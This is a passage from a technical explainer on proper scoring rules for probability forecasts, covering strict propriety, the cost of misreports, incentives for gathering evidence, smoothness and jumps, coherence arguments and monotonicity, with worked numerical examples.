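| 80% to 88.9% | 3 | +3 | −7 |
| 88.9% to 94.1% | 4 | +4 | −15 |
| 94.1% to 97.0% | 5 | +5 | −31 |

During the game, she only has to name her band. If she named a higher band, she would take at least one unfavourable bet, and if she named a lower one, she would pass up a favourable bet. If her probability is 89%, she expects 1.91 points from her own band, 1.90 from the band below and 1.04 from the band above.

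In BitBets, every report within a band earns the same. A player who is 89% sure and one who is 94% sure hold the same four bets, so neither can gain or lose by reporting the other's confidence. Each bet is a threshold rule with its cutoff at k/(k+1), and no cutoff lies between those two reports. BitBets is therefore proper but not strictly proper, as Huggard notes.

The four-level table would also become proper if its "80%" option were labelled "73.3% to 93.9%", with the points unchanged. The original labels made it natural for players to choose the nearest number, which was often a poor choice.

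Huggard suggests capping the number of bets for beginners. With a cap of three, nobody can lose more than 7 points on a question, but all forecasts above 80% fall into one band. A designer who wants strictness can instead offer bets at all odds from 1:1 upwards. If the stakes shrink in proportion to the odds, a player who reports odds of x to 1 wins ln x points if she is right and loses x−1 if she is wrong, and her only best report is her true odds.

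### Strict among which forecasts?

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* defines strict propriety relative to a class of allowed forecasts, because a rule can be strictly proper for one class and not for another. If 30% and 80% are the only probabilities a forecaster can believe or report, zero-one scoring is strictly proper, because the two lie on opposite sides of 50%. If 60% is also allowed, zero-one scoring is no longer strictly proper, because 60% and 80% always receive the same score. BitBets is strictly proper among 60%, 70%, 85% and 90%, which lie in four different bands.

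Whether honesty is the only best report also depends on what the evaluator feeds into the rule. Raghu and colleagues study language-model agents that state, after each step of a task, how likely they are to eventually succeed. Suppose an evaluator averages these probabilities and gives the average a quadratic score. An agent that reports 20% and then 80% gets the same score as one that reports 50% twice. The quadratic rule is strictly proper for the average, but it gives every sequence with that average the same score. Scoring each step separately with a strictly proper rule, and adding up the scores with positive weights, makes the total depend on each probability rather than only on their average.

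### What a small misreport costs

Strict propriety guarantees that a misreport costs something, without saying how much. For small misreports, a simple formula gives the answer.

As before, a forecaster expects to lose |c−p| times the weight at each cutoff c between her belief p and her report r. If the weight is nearly constant over such a short stretch, the losses rise steadily from zero at p to |r−p|w(p) at r. On a graph they form a triangle with base |r−p| and height |r−p|w(p). Its area is the total loss, and since w(p) = G″(p),

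expected loss ≈ ½G″(p)(r−p)².

For a belief of 70% and a report of 80%, the formula gives a loss of 0.01 under the quadratic rule, which is exact because G″ is always 2. Under the logarithmic rule, G″(0.7) = 1/(0.7×0.3) = 4.76, and the formula gives 0.024. The exact loss is 0.028, because the weight rises to 6.25 as the cutoff moves to 80%. The approximation gets worse near 0% and 100%, where the logarithmic weights change fast. For a belief of 1% and a report of 2%, the formula gives 0.005, but the true loss is 0.003.

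Because the difference is squared, small misreports barely lower a forecaster's expected score. If a client pays her $100 times her quadratic score, a misreport of ten percentage points costs her a dollar on average, and a misreport of one point costs her a cent. A forecaster with even a slight outside reason to shade her report, such as wanting to agree with a colleague, may well accept the loss of a cent.

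The logarithmic loss of 0.028 and the quadratic loss of 0.01 cannot be compared directly, because the two rules use different scales. Tripling every quadratic score, for example, would raise the quadratic loss to 0.03. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) choose a common scale on which a report of 50% always scores zero, and a forecaster who knows the true chance of every event averages one point when all chances are equally common. On this scale, the misreport of 80% loses 0.12 under the quadratic rule and 0.15 under the logarithmic rule.

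The rules still differ in where they put their incentives. These are the values of G″ on the common scale:

| Belief | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 21 | 27 |
| 70% | 24 | 25 | 22 |
| 90% | 24 | 58 | 13 |
| 99% | 24 | 523 | 10 |

The choice of scoring rule has little effect on how much expected score forecasters lose by a small misreport when they believe the probability is around 50% or 70%, but a very large effect when they are nearly certain.

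### Paying an expert to gather evidence

So far the forecaster's belief has been fixed, but in practice she often decides how much work to put into forming it. Neyman and colleagues model an expert who will be paid according to her forecast of one coin flip tomorrow. The coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Today she can flip the coin as often as she likes, at a cost of c per flip, and after k heads in n flips she believes the probability of heads tomorrow is (k+1)/(n+2). They compare this to ensemble weather forecasting, in which forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Each run takes computing time, and the share of runs that produce rain becomes the forecast.

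After n flips, one more flip moves her belief up or down by a small amount, with a variance of about p(1−p)/n². The gain in her expected score is about ½G″(p) times that variance. She stops when the gain no longer covers the cost, which happens after roughly

n = √[p(1−p)G″(p)/(2c)] flips.

Suppose she loses 0.0001 points on the common scale for each flip. Under the quadratic rule, this formula gives about 173 flips for a fair coin but only 75 for a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, G″(p) is proportional to 1/[p(1−p)], so the chance of heads cancels out and she makes about 161 flips regardless of the coin's bias.

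The typical error of a belief based on n flips is √[p(1−p)/n]. Putting in the number of flips and averaging over all coins leads to the index that Neyman and colleagues use to compare rules:

index = ∫₀¹ [p(1−p)/G″(p)]^(1/4) dp.

They prove that, for rules meeting some technical conditions, the expert's average error approaches about 0.95 × c^(1/4) × index as the cost per flip, c, shrinks. A lower index therefore means more precise forecasts. Their simulations suggest that the index also ranks rules sensibly when flips cost more.

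| Rule | Index | Extra payment needed to match the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.253 | none |
| Logarithmic | 0.260 | about 13% |
| Quadratic | 0.279 | about 50% |
| Spherical | 0.296 | about 90% |

The last column follows from the fourth root in the error formula. Multiplying all the scores by a number has the same effect as dividing the cost of a flip by that number, so doubling the payments reduces the average error by only 16%. Closing the gaps between the indices by raising payments is therefore expensive, even though the gaps look small.

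For beliefs above 50%, the best rule has G″(p) proportional to p^(1/5)(1−p)^(−7/5), and for beliefs below 50%, the mirror image. This weight grows even faster near certainty than the logarithmic rule's. The rule concentrates its incentives near certainty because a coin that nearly always lands the same way takes fewer flips to estimate accurately. Like the logarithmic rule, it has the drawback that a forecaster can lose an unlimited number of points for a confident mistake.

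The ranking depends on what the client wants to minimise. Neyman and colleagues repeat the analysis for higher powers of the error, which count large errors more heavily. The logarithmic rule is nearly optimal for the fourth power. The quadratic rule is nearly optimal for the sixteenth, because it leads to more flips around 50%, where the errors are largest.

Which strictly proper rule best rewards effort also seems to depend on how the evidence is modelled. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, keep an honest forecaster's expected score between 0 and 1 and look for the rule that gives her the strongest incentive to gather more evidence in the worst case. They find that the logarithmic rule is optimal among smooth rules when the evidence comes from coin flips, and that the quadratic rule is optimal when they assume only that each new piece of evidence moves the forecast less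 and less.

### When one cutoff is enough

A rule that isn't strict can reward effort better than any of these. The forecaster from earlier starts at 50% and can look at a radar image that will move her to 80% or 20%. Under the quadratic rule, looking raises her expected score by 0.09. Under zero-one scoring, which also keeps every score between 0 and 1, looking raises it by 0.30, because her chance of a correct call goes from 50% to 80%.

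Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, prove that a V-shaped G with its corner at the forecaster's starting belief gives her the largest possible incentive to make an effort, if she can make either one fixed effort or none, the scores have fixed limits, and the client knows that belief. Where the best rule offers a gain of 0.1, the quadratic rule may offer only 0.01. The V-shaped rule is not strictly proper, but Li and colleagues consider this a minor problem, since mixing in a tiny share of a strictly proper rule would make it so while barely reducing the incentive.

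A client who will use a forecast for only one decision has a further reason to settle for propriety. Consider a balloonist who stays on the ground whenever the chance of a storm is above 5%. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, the threshold rule with cutoff c measures the losses of someone for whom a false alarm costs c/(1−c) times as much as a missed event. For the balloonist this ratio is 1 to 19. Suppose that the true chance of a storm is 2%, 10%, 50% or 90%, each on a quarter of days, and that she can hire one of two forecasters:

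| True chance | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% |
| 10% | 10% | 6% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% |

Compared with perfect forecasts, A loses 0.02 points a day on average under the quadratic rule and B loses less than 0.001, so the rule strongly favours B. But the difference between 50% and 90% doesn't matter to the balloonist, because she stays at home either way. If she follows B's forecasts, she stays on the ground on every 2% day, when she could have flown. A's forecasts never mislead her, so the threshold rule at 5% ranks A first.

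This argument holds only while the balloonist is the sole user. Under the threshold rule, A could report 100% whenever the chance of a storm is above 5%, with no penalty. Someone who uses the same forecast but cancels picnics at 30% would then stay home needlessly on days when the chance is only 10%. The balloonist would have the same problem if she bought a sturdier balloon and raised her cutoff to 15%.

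## Smoothness: small changes in forecast, small changes in score

The threshold rule that suits the balloonist can give two nearly identical forecasts very different scores. If a storm comes, a forecaster who said 5.1% scores 0.95 points, and one who said 4.9% scores 0. Under the quadratic rule, their scores would differ by less than 0.004. The quadratic rule is smooth, unlike the threshold rule, but "smooth" can mean several things.

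### Four strengths

- A score is *continuous* if it never jumps. As one report approaches another, its score approaches the other's score.
- A score is *differentiable* if its graph has a slope at every report, which rules out kinks as well as jumps.
- A score is *infinitely differentiable* if the slope also has a slope, and so on without end.
- A score has *limited slope* if there is a number M such that moving the report by a distance d never changes the score by more than M × d. Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity.

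An infinitely differentiable score is differentiable, and therefore continuous. A limit on the slope rules out jumps but allows kinks. A differentiable score can still have unlimited slope, as the logarithmic rule does. If it rains, the rule's slope at a report of r is 1/r, which is 2 at 50%, 100 at 1% and 10,000 at 0.01%. Raising the report from 50% to 51% then gains 0.02 points, while raising it from 1% to 2% gains 0.69.

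When a proper rule is a mixture of threshold rules with weight w(c) on cutoff c, the slope of its score at forecast r is (1−r)w(r) if the event happens and −r·w(r) if it doesn't. The slope therefore has a limit exactly when the weight does, and an abrupt change in the weight puts a kink in the scores.

| Rule | Continuous | Differentiable | Infinitely differentiable | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
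| Linear | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Quadratic | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| Spherical | yes | yes | yes | about 1.6 |
| Logarithmic | yes | yes | yes | no limit |
| Mixture with weight 1 below 50% and 3 above | yes | no | no | 3 |
| Threshold rules, BitBets | no | no | no | no limit |

For the logarithmic rule, the entries describe reports strictly between 0% and 100%. If the report is 0% and it rains, the score is minus infinity. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) count the rule as continuous anyway in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, because the score falls towards minus infinity as the report approaches 0%. The rule that Neyman and colleagues found best for precision is differentiable, but its slope has a kink at 50%.

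### Jumps come from corners

The scores are continuous exactly where G has no corner. The two scores for a report are the heights, at 0 and 1, of the tangent to G at that report. Where G bends gradually, a small change in the report tilts the tangent only slightly, so both scores change only slightly. At a corner, the tangent's slope jumps from its value on the left to its value on the right, and the scores jump too.

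If the slope of G rises by J at a corner c, the tangent pivots about the corner, so its right end jumps up by (1−c)J and its left end jumps down by cJ. For the traveller who rides across campus when the chance of snow is above ¾, the slope of G rises by 8, from −8 to 0. As the report passes ¾, the payoff therefore rises by 2 if it snows, from 2 to 4, and falls by 6 if it is clear, from 10 to 4.

G is continuous at c even though the scores jump there. A forecaster who believes exactly c gains (1−c)J with probability c and loses cJ with probability 1−c, so the two jumps cancel in expectation. Predd and colleagues derive the continuity of G from its convexity, which holds for every proper rule, whether or not its scores are continuous. A convex curve can't jump inside its interval, and it can have corners at only countably many points, so a proper rule can jump at only countably many reports.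 A jump in the score for one outcome, rainy or dry, also forces a jump in the score for the other.

The score at the corner depends on which line the designer picks there. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) uses V-shaped rules with a flat line at the tip. With the tip at 70%, a report above it scores 0.3 if the event happens and −0.7 if it doesn't. A report below it scores −0.3 and 0.7, respectively. A report of exactly 70% scores zero either way.

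G can jump at 0% and 100%, but only if the rule has an infinite penalty. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, give a strictly proper rule in which S(r,1) is ln r − r, while S(r,0) is −1−r for every report above 0% and zero for a report of exactly 0%. Someone who is certain that the event won't happen gets a one-point bonus for reporting 0%. Anyone with the slightest doubt would avoid that report, because it scores minus infinity if the event happens.

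### Smooth without being strict, strict without being smooth

A rule can be strictly proper and still jump. Schervish and colleagues start from the quadratic rule and, in effect, subtract half a point whenever the report is on the wrong side of 50%, with 50% itself counting as below:

| Report | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or below | ½ − (1−r)² | 1 − r² |
| Above 50% | 1 − (1−r)² | ½ − r² |

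In terms of thresholds, this adds a lump of weight at the 50% cutoff to the quadratic rule's even weight. Every interval of cutoffs still has positive weight, so the honest report is still the only one with the best expected score. But if it rains, raising the report from 50% to 50.1% raises the score from 0.25 to 0.75.

We can make a rule that is continuous but not strictly proper by removing all the quadratic rule's weight between 40% and 60%. The scores rise and fall as before outside that range, but every report from 40% to 60% scores 0.64 whatever the weather. A forecaster who believes 50% therefore gets the same score for reporting 45%. This rule has kinks at 40% and 60%, which disappear if the weight fades to zero gradually on either side of the gap, for example as e^(−1/d) at a distance d from it. The rule then has all four strengths of smoothness, but the forecaster who believes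 50% still has no reason to report 50% rather than 45%.

### Reasons to want a smooth rule

Greenberg wants scores to be continuous because jumps would surprise users, except that he allows the displayed points to be rounded to whole numbers. This is a designer's judgement, and it seems sensible, but continuity alone doesn't give users what they expect. Suppose a threshold rule has its cutoff at 90%, and a designer spreads its weight evenly over the cutoffs from 90% to 90.1%. The scores are now continuous, but a user who moves from 90% to 90.1% still gets the whole jump. A low limit on the slope would help her. In an app that accepts only whole percentages, continuity makes no difference, because a continuous curve can pass through any set of scores at those percentages.

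Users may also accept a jump if they can see the reason for it. In *BitBets*, each jump comes from a bet the player chose to accept, though Huggard suggests a continuous version for apps.

Jumps could also let a forecaster game the score. Under a proper rule, she can't raise her expected score by moving her report across a cutoff, but she may have an outside reason to want her points on dry days. Under the quadratic rule with the lump at 50%, if she believes the chance of rain is 50.5% and reports 49.5%, she loses only about 0.005 points on average and moves half a point from rainy days to dry days.

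Jumps do more harm when an evaluator chooses the cutoff after seeing the results. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, study penalties for a whole record of forecasts. One of these, U-calibration, measures how much worse the forecasts did than the best constant forecast, under the bounded proper rule that makes this gap largest. This can punish honesty. Suppose the chance of rain starts at 50%, then rises by a tiny amount after each rainy day and falls after each dry one, with each move half the size of the last. Every rainy day's chance is then below the final value, and every dry day's is above it. A threshold rule with its cutoff at the final value therefore marks an honest forecaster wrong every day. Her penalty grows in proportion to the number of days, while the penalty for always reporting 50% grows only with the square root of that number.

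Qiao and Zhao prove that this is hard to avoid. If a measure protects every decision-maker and gives a low penalty to constant 50% forecasts of fair coins, some dishonest forecaster can do far better than an honest one. The conflict largely disappears if random noise blurs the true chances, because they can no longer be arranged as precisely around a cutoff.

People who train a computer program to forecast have a more practical reason to want a scoring rule with a usable slope. The usual method adjusts the program in whichever direction raises its score, and the slope gives that direction. If the program reports a 30% chance of rain and it rains, the slope is 1.4 under the quadratic rule and 3.3 under the logarithmic rule, so training raises the report under either rule. Zero-one scoring has a slope of zero everywhere except at its jump, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the program.

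A limit on the slope is less clearly an advantage here. Many programs compute the logarithm of the odds, ln[r/(1−r)], and turn it into a probability only at the end. When it rains, the logarithmic rule's slope with respect to the log-odds is 1−r, which never exceeds 1, and the quadratic rule's is 2r(1−r)². For a program that reported 1% before a rainy day, the slopes are 0.99 and 0.02, so the quadratic rule pushes it about one-fiftieth as hard to correct a bad mistake.

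A limited slope also keeps the penalty small when a forecast is slightly off. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) consider a simple way to improve on another forecaster. The method replaces each of her forecasts with the fraction of times the event happened when she gave the same number in the past. In the long run, this corrects her calibration while keeping whatever information her forecasts carry. Foster and Hart prove that the method works under every proper rule with limited slope, but not under every bounded proper rule.

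The improver can do badly under zero-one scoring when rainy and dry days alternate. Suppose the other forecaster always gives the same number, and it rains on the first day and every second day after that. From the second day on, the improver forecasts 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60% and so on, with 50% on each rainy day and a higher number on each dry day. If 50% counts as a forecast of no rain, zero-one scoring marks all of these forecasts wrong, while a constant forecast of 50% would be right half the time. Under the quadratic rule, the improver's disadvantage fades as its forecasts settle towards 50%.

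### Reasons to want a jump

Some decisions flip at a cutoff, and a score that measures a forecast's value to the person deciding must jump there too. The traveller either rides or walks, so a smooth score would misstate the loss from a forecast on the wrong side of ¾. Smooth rules suit choices that people can adjust by degrees. Suppose a council can spread any amount of salt from none to a full load, and needs a full load if the roads freeze and none if they don't. If its loss is the square of the difference between the share of a load it spread and the share it needed, then its payoff from following a forecast is a version of the quadratic rule.

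Small misreports lower the expected score only slightly under the quadratic rule, and Foster and Hart show that the same holds for every proper rule with limited slope. If the limit is M, a misreport lowers the expected score by at most M times the square of its distance from the belief. If the scores are bounded but the slope is not, the loss can be proportional to the distance. A forecaster who believes 51% and reports 49% loses 0.02 points on average under zero-one scoring and 0.0004 under the quadratic rule. The larger loss is more useful if the client's decision depends on whether the chance is above 50%.

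The V-shaped rule that best rewards effort also relies on a jump. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) describes it as a choice between two tickets. If the forecaster starts at 20%, one ticket pays 1 point if the event happens, and the other pays 0.25 points if it doesn't. Both are worth 0.2 points to her at first, so anything she learns gives her a reason to prefer one of them. The paper adds that the best rule for her belief at one time is not the best for her belief at another. If she starts at 20% and the cutoff between the tickets is at 50%, evidence that moves her to 10% or 30% gains her nothing.

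A single jump is therefore risky for a client who doesn't know where the forecaster starts. Li and colleagues show that in this case the quadratic rule comes within a constant factor of the best single rule.

### Continuity and the axioms of probability

Philosophers also use continuity in an argument that a person's degrees of belief should obey the axioms of probability. Beliefs that do so are called coherent. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance and dry weather a 70% chance is incoherent, because the two should add up to 100%.

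Suppose we score both of her forecasts with the quadratic rule and add the scores. She gets 1.35 if it rains and 1.55 if it stays dry. Forecasts of 45% for rain and 55% for dry weather would have scored 1.395 and 1.595, which is better in both cases. Predd and colleagues prove that under a continuous, strictly proper rule, for any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set that scores higher whatever happens. They also prove that no other set of forecasts scores at least as well as a coherent set in every case.

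Their proof is geometric. We can plot the two forecasts as a point in a square, with rain on one axis and dry weather on the other. The coherent forecasts form the diagonal from (1,0), where it certainly rains, to (0,1), where it certainly doesn't. The point (0.6, 0.7) lies off this line, and the nearest point on it is (0.45, 0.55). By Pythagoras' theorem, the nearest point is closer than (0.6, 0.7) to both ends of the line, and under the quadratic rule, closer means a higher score. For other rules, a Bregman divergence replaces squared distance. The proof needs G to have a slope everywhere, so it fails where G has a corner, and Predd and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for rules whose scores jump.

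Schervish and colleagues showed that it doesn't. Their counterexample is the quadratic rule with a lump at 50%, applied to the same incoherent forecasts:

| Forecasts for rain and dry weather | Total if it rains | Total if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 51% and 49% | 1.52 | 0.48 |
| 49% and 51% | 0.48 | 1.52 |
| 55% and 65% | 0.88 | 1.08 |

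No coherent pair scores better than 60% and 70% in both kinds of weather. A pair that favours one kind of weather scores badly in the other, and 50% and 50% scores slightly worse than 60% and 70% on a dry day. The forecaster would be sure to score better with 55% and 65%, but those forecasts are also incoherent. So the argument can show that something is wrong with her beliefs without providing a coherent replacement that is sure to score better.

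Schervish and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, she can still guarantee an improvement on average by choosing her forecasts at random. If she reports 51% and 49% with probability 0.4, and 49% and 51% with probability 0.6, her average total is 0.90 on a rainy day and 1.10 on a dry one. Both averages are better than what 60% and 70% would score. This may not help the philosophical argument, because a random choice between two sets of forecasts is not a set of degrees of belief.

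Predd and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the total score is the sum of separate scores for each event. Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, proved the result without this assumption for strictly proper rules that are continuous on the coherent forecasts. Richard Pettigrew had announced this more general result earlier, but his proof was flawed. Michael Nielsen found a correct proof at about the same time as Pruss.

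*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) identifies the weakest condition that can replace continuity. For a yes/no question, each coherent forecast can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its scores if the event happens and if it doesn't. Under the spherical rule, these points form a quarter circle. Pruss adds 1 to the score of a forecast on the right side of 50%, which splits the curve into two arcs with a gap between them. One arc ends at about (1.71, 0.71) and the other at about (0.71, 1.71).

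The rule is still strictly proper, but the gap allows an incoherent forecast that no coherent one is certain to beat. Suppose the designer gives some incoherent forecast a score of 1.2 whatever happens. An honest, coherent forecaster always expects at least 1.207, so she has no reason to switch to it. But no point on either arc has both coordinates above 1.2. When all scores are finite, Pruss's condition is that the curve has no such gap on its upper right side, where raising the score for one outcome means lowering it for the other. For yes/no questions, this rules out every jump strictly between 0% and 100%.

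It allows some jumps at the ends. If we add a large or even infinite penalty to the quadratic rule for giving zero probability to what then happens, the scores jump at reports of exactly 0% and 100%. But forecasts very close to certainty still score almost what they did before, so no gap opens and the theorem holds. Pruss doesn't recommend such rules for general use, but he sees some sense in the penalty, because someone who gives zero probability to the truth can't correct the mistake by ordinary updating on any evidence she thought possible.

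## Prediction-monotonicity: better forecasts should earn better scores

Smoothness limits how much a score changes when the report changes, but not the direction of the change. A smooth rule could give a forecaster a lower score for saying 90% before a rainy day than for saying 70%. Prediction-monotonicity rules this out by requiring S(r,1) to rise and S(r,0) to fall as r increases.

Prediction-monotonicity concerns the score a forecaster receives after the event. Order-sensitivity uses another natural meaning of "better", based on the score she expects beforehand. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, a report of 75% represents her belief better than a report of 95%, so it should have the higher expected score, even though 95% will earn more if it rains. For yes/no questions, propriety guarantees both conditions, at least in forms that allow ties.

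### Why proper rules are monotonic

Suppose a designer worries about overconfidence, so she decides that when it rains, a report of 80% earns 1 point and a report of 90% earns only 0.9. She hopes to keep the rule proper by adjusting the scores for dry days.

Suppose a forecast of 90% scores 0.1 points less than a forecast of 80% when it rains. For a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 90%, reporting 90% instead of 80% then lowers her expected score by 0.09 through rainy days. She expects a dry day only 10% of the time, so to make up for this, a forecast of 90% must score at least 0.9 points more than a forecast of 80% on dry days. But then a forecaster who believes 80% does better by reporting 90%, because she loses 0.08 on average from rainy days and gains at least 0.18 from dry ones. So no choice of dry-day scores gives both forecasters their best expected score for reporting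 honestly.

The general proof uses the same two comparisons. Take any two probabilities p and r, and let

A = S(p,1) − S(r,1) and B = S(p,0) − S(r,0)

be the points gained by reporting p instead of r on a rainy day and on a dry day. Under a proper rule, a forecaster who believes p can't gain by reporting r, and one who believes r can't gain by reporting p:

pA + (1−p)B ≥ 0

rA + (1−r)B ≤ 0.

Multiply the top line by 1−r and the bottom line by 1−p, then subtract. The B terms cancel, which leaves

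(p−r)(S(p,1) − S(r,1)) ≥ 0.

So if p is larger than r, a forecast of p earns at least as much as a forecast of r when it rains. Multiplying by r and p instead cancels the A terms and shows that S(r,0) never rises as r increases.

The proof doesn't assume that the scores are smooth, so it also covers threshold rules, whose scores jump only upward as the forecast improves. The result still holds with infinite penalties, provided that scores are finite for reports strictly between 0% and 100%. A proper rule can then give minus infinity only to a report of 0% before a rainy day or 100% before a dry one, and those reports should get the lowest scores anyway. Pruss describes the result as well known and cites Schervish's 1989 paper for it.

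The choice between strictly proper rules therefore can't change who wins on a single yes/no question. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that these three rules always rank forecasters the same way when there are only two outcomes. But they can rank forecasters differently on total scores over several questions. Suppose it rains on two days, and Alice said 1% and 100% while Bob said 25% and 30%. Alice is ahead under the quadratic rule, 1.02 to 0.95, but far behind under the logarithmic rule, −4.61 to −2.59.

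### Strict monotonicity and strict propriety

The proof allows ties, and threshold rules have many of them. For smooth proper rules, the slopes of the two scores show where ties come from. With G″(r) as the weight on cutoff r, these slopes are

slope of S(r,1) = (1−r)G″(r)

slope of S(r,0) = −rG″(r).

Since G is convex, G″ is never negative, which proves monotonicity a second time. The scores are constant over a range of reports exactly when G″ is zero there, which means G is linear on that range. Strict propriety is equivalent to G having no linear piece, so a smooth proper rule is strictly proper exactly when S(r,1) is strictly increasing. S(r,0) is then strictly decreasing as well.

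Prediction-monotonicity still holds if G″ has an isolated zero. For example, if the weight on cutoff c is (c−½)², both scores have zero slope at 50%, but S(r,1) still rises on either side of that point, so no two reports get the same score.

The equivalence also holds for rules with jumps. All reports strictly inside a straight piece of G have the same tangent line and therefore the same pair of scores. So a designer who knows her rule is proper can check whether it is strictly proper by looking at the scores for one outcome.

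### Why monotonic rules can still be improper

The linear rule shows that monotonicity doesn't imply propriety. Its scores, r and 1−r, are strictly monotonic and infinitely differentiable, but it rewards exaggeration.

Under a smooth proper rule, the two slopes above mean that a forecaster who raises her report r slightly gains (1−r)G″(r) points per unit of change if the day is rainy and loses rG″(r) if it is dry. The ratio of loss to gain is therefore r/(1−r), which is 1 at a report of 50%, 2.33 at 70% and 9 at 90%. Under the linear rule, the ratio is 1 at every report. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% then expects to gain from every increase, so she does best to report 100%. Monotonicity only requires the ratio to be positive, while propriety requires it to be r/(1−r).

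A designer who cares mainly about the rainy-day scores still has a lot of freedom, because Pruss's formula supplies the dry-day scores for any finite S(r,1) that never falls. Suppose she wants to pay nothing for reports up to 50%, 1 point for reports above 50% and up to 80%, and 3 points for anything higher. The price at 50% is 1, so the one-point step there costs 1 point on dry days. The price at 80% is 4, so the two-point step there costs another 8:

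| Report | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 50%, up to 80% | 1 | −1 |
| Above 80% | 3 | −9 |

A forecaster who puts the probability at 70% expects 0.4 points from the middle row, zero from the top row and −0.6 from the bottom row. The designer could also start from the dry-day scores, since Pruss proves the matching result for any S(r,0) that never increases as r increases.

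Monotonicity also gives a quick test of whether the difference between two proper rules is itself proper. If both rules are continuous at 0% and 100%, their difference is proper exactly when its score for rain never falls as the reported chance of rain rises. For example, the quadratic rule minus the spherical rule isn't proper, because its score for rain falls from 0.085 at a report of 40% to 0.008 at 60%. If we first multiply the quadratic scores by 1.5, the difference is proper, because its score for rain rises all the way from a report of 0% to a report of 100%.

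### Expected scores and order-sensitivity

Weighting the slopes of the two scores by the forecaster's belief p gives the slope of her expected score:

p(1−r)G″(r) − (1−p)rG″(r) = (p−r)G″(r).

The slope of her expected score is never negative when the report is below her belief and never positive when it is above. So moving the report toward her belief never lowers her expected score, and under a strictly proper rule always raises it.

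Threshold rules offer a way to prove the same result without using slopes. If a forecaster believes 70%, moving her report from 80% to 90% puts her on the wrong side of more cutoffs without putting her on the right side of any others. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* proves order-sensitivity this way, first for rules with a single cutoff and then for mixtures of those rules.

Order-sensitivity lets us compare some pairs of forecasters who are both wrong. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80% on half of days and 20% on the rest. One forecaster always says 50%. Another gets the pattern backwards, saying 20% when the chance is 80% and 80% when it is 20%. The constant forecast always lies between the truth and the backwards forecast, so it scores at least as well on average under every proper rule. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* uses this argument to rank a forecaster who always gives the long-run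 average above one who always departs from it in the wrong direction.

The argument doesn't apply to reports on opposite sides of the belief. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, compares errors of the same size in both directions for an event that is more likely than not. The two errors cost the same under the quadratic rule. Under the logarithmic rule the overconfident error costs more, and under the spherical rule the cautious one does. These are the expected losses for a belief of 70%:

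| Report | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0100 | 0.0216 | 0.0127 |
| 79% | 0.0081 | 0.0223 | 0.0080 |
| 80% | 0.0100 | 0.0282 | 0.0097 |

When the probability is 70%, the logarithmic rule scores a report of 79% slightly worse on average than one of 60%, although 79% is closer. This is because the rule's weight on cutoffs grows from 4.2 at 60% to 6.3 at 80%, so an overconfident report crosses heavier cutoffs than a cautious one. The spherical rule's weight shrinks from 2.7 to 1.8 over the same range. A threshold rule can be far more lopsided. With a cutoff at 75%, a forecaster who believes 70% loses nothing by reporting 10%, but loses 0.05 points on average by reporting 76%.

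### Moving a whole distribution towards the belief

With three or more outcomes, a forecaster reports a list of probabilities, and it's less clear what it means for one report to lie between another report and her belief. Even the scores she receives are harder to order, because she can raise the probability of one outcome by lowering the others in many different ways.

Two reports are still easy to compare when one lies on the straight line between the forecaster's belief and the other. Suppose she believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. The reversed report is 10%, 20% and 70%, and the report halfway between it and her belief is 40%, 20% and 40%. Under the logarithmic rule, she expects to lose 0.25 points with the halfway report and 1.17 with the reversed one, compared with reporting her belief.

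The same order holds under every proper rule, apart from possible ties. Fissler and Ziegel give a proof in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, adapted from one by Robert Nau. Let s be a report on the straight line between a report r and the belief p, so that s = μp + (1−μ)r for some μ between 0 and 1. Write E(q;r) for the expected score of report r to someone with belief q. Because s is a mixture of p and r, any report's expected score under belief s is the same mixture of its expected scores under p and r. Someone who believes s can't gain by reporting r, so

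μE(p;s) + (1−μ)E(r;s) ≥ μE(p;r) + (1−μ)E(r;r).

Someone who believes r can't gain by reporting s, so E(r;r) ≥ E(r;s). Rearranging the longer inequality and applying the shorter one gives

μ[E(p;s) − E(p;r)] ≥ (1−μ)[E(r;r) − E(r;s)] ≥ 0.

So s does at least as well as r for someone who believes p. If the rule is strictly proper, it does better.

This also means that, under a strictly proper rule, the expected score has no local maximum other than at the honest report, because moving any dishonest report slightly straight towards the belief raises the expected score.

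Off the straight line, proper rules can disagree. With the same belief of 70%, 20% and 10%, compare these two reports:

| Sunny, cloudy, rainy | Quadratic loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55%, 35%, 10% | 0.045 | 0.057 |
| 70%, 10%, 20% | 0.020 | 0.069 |

The quadratic loss, here the sum of the squared differences, is lower for the bottom report, while the logarithmic loss is lower for the top one. Neither report lies on the straight line between the other and the belief, so propriety doesn't determine which is better.

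### Effective rules

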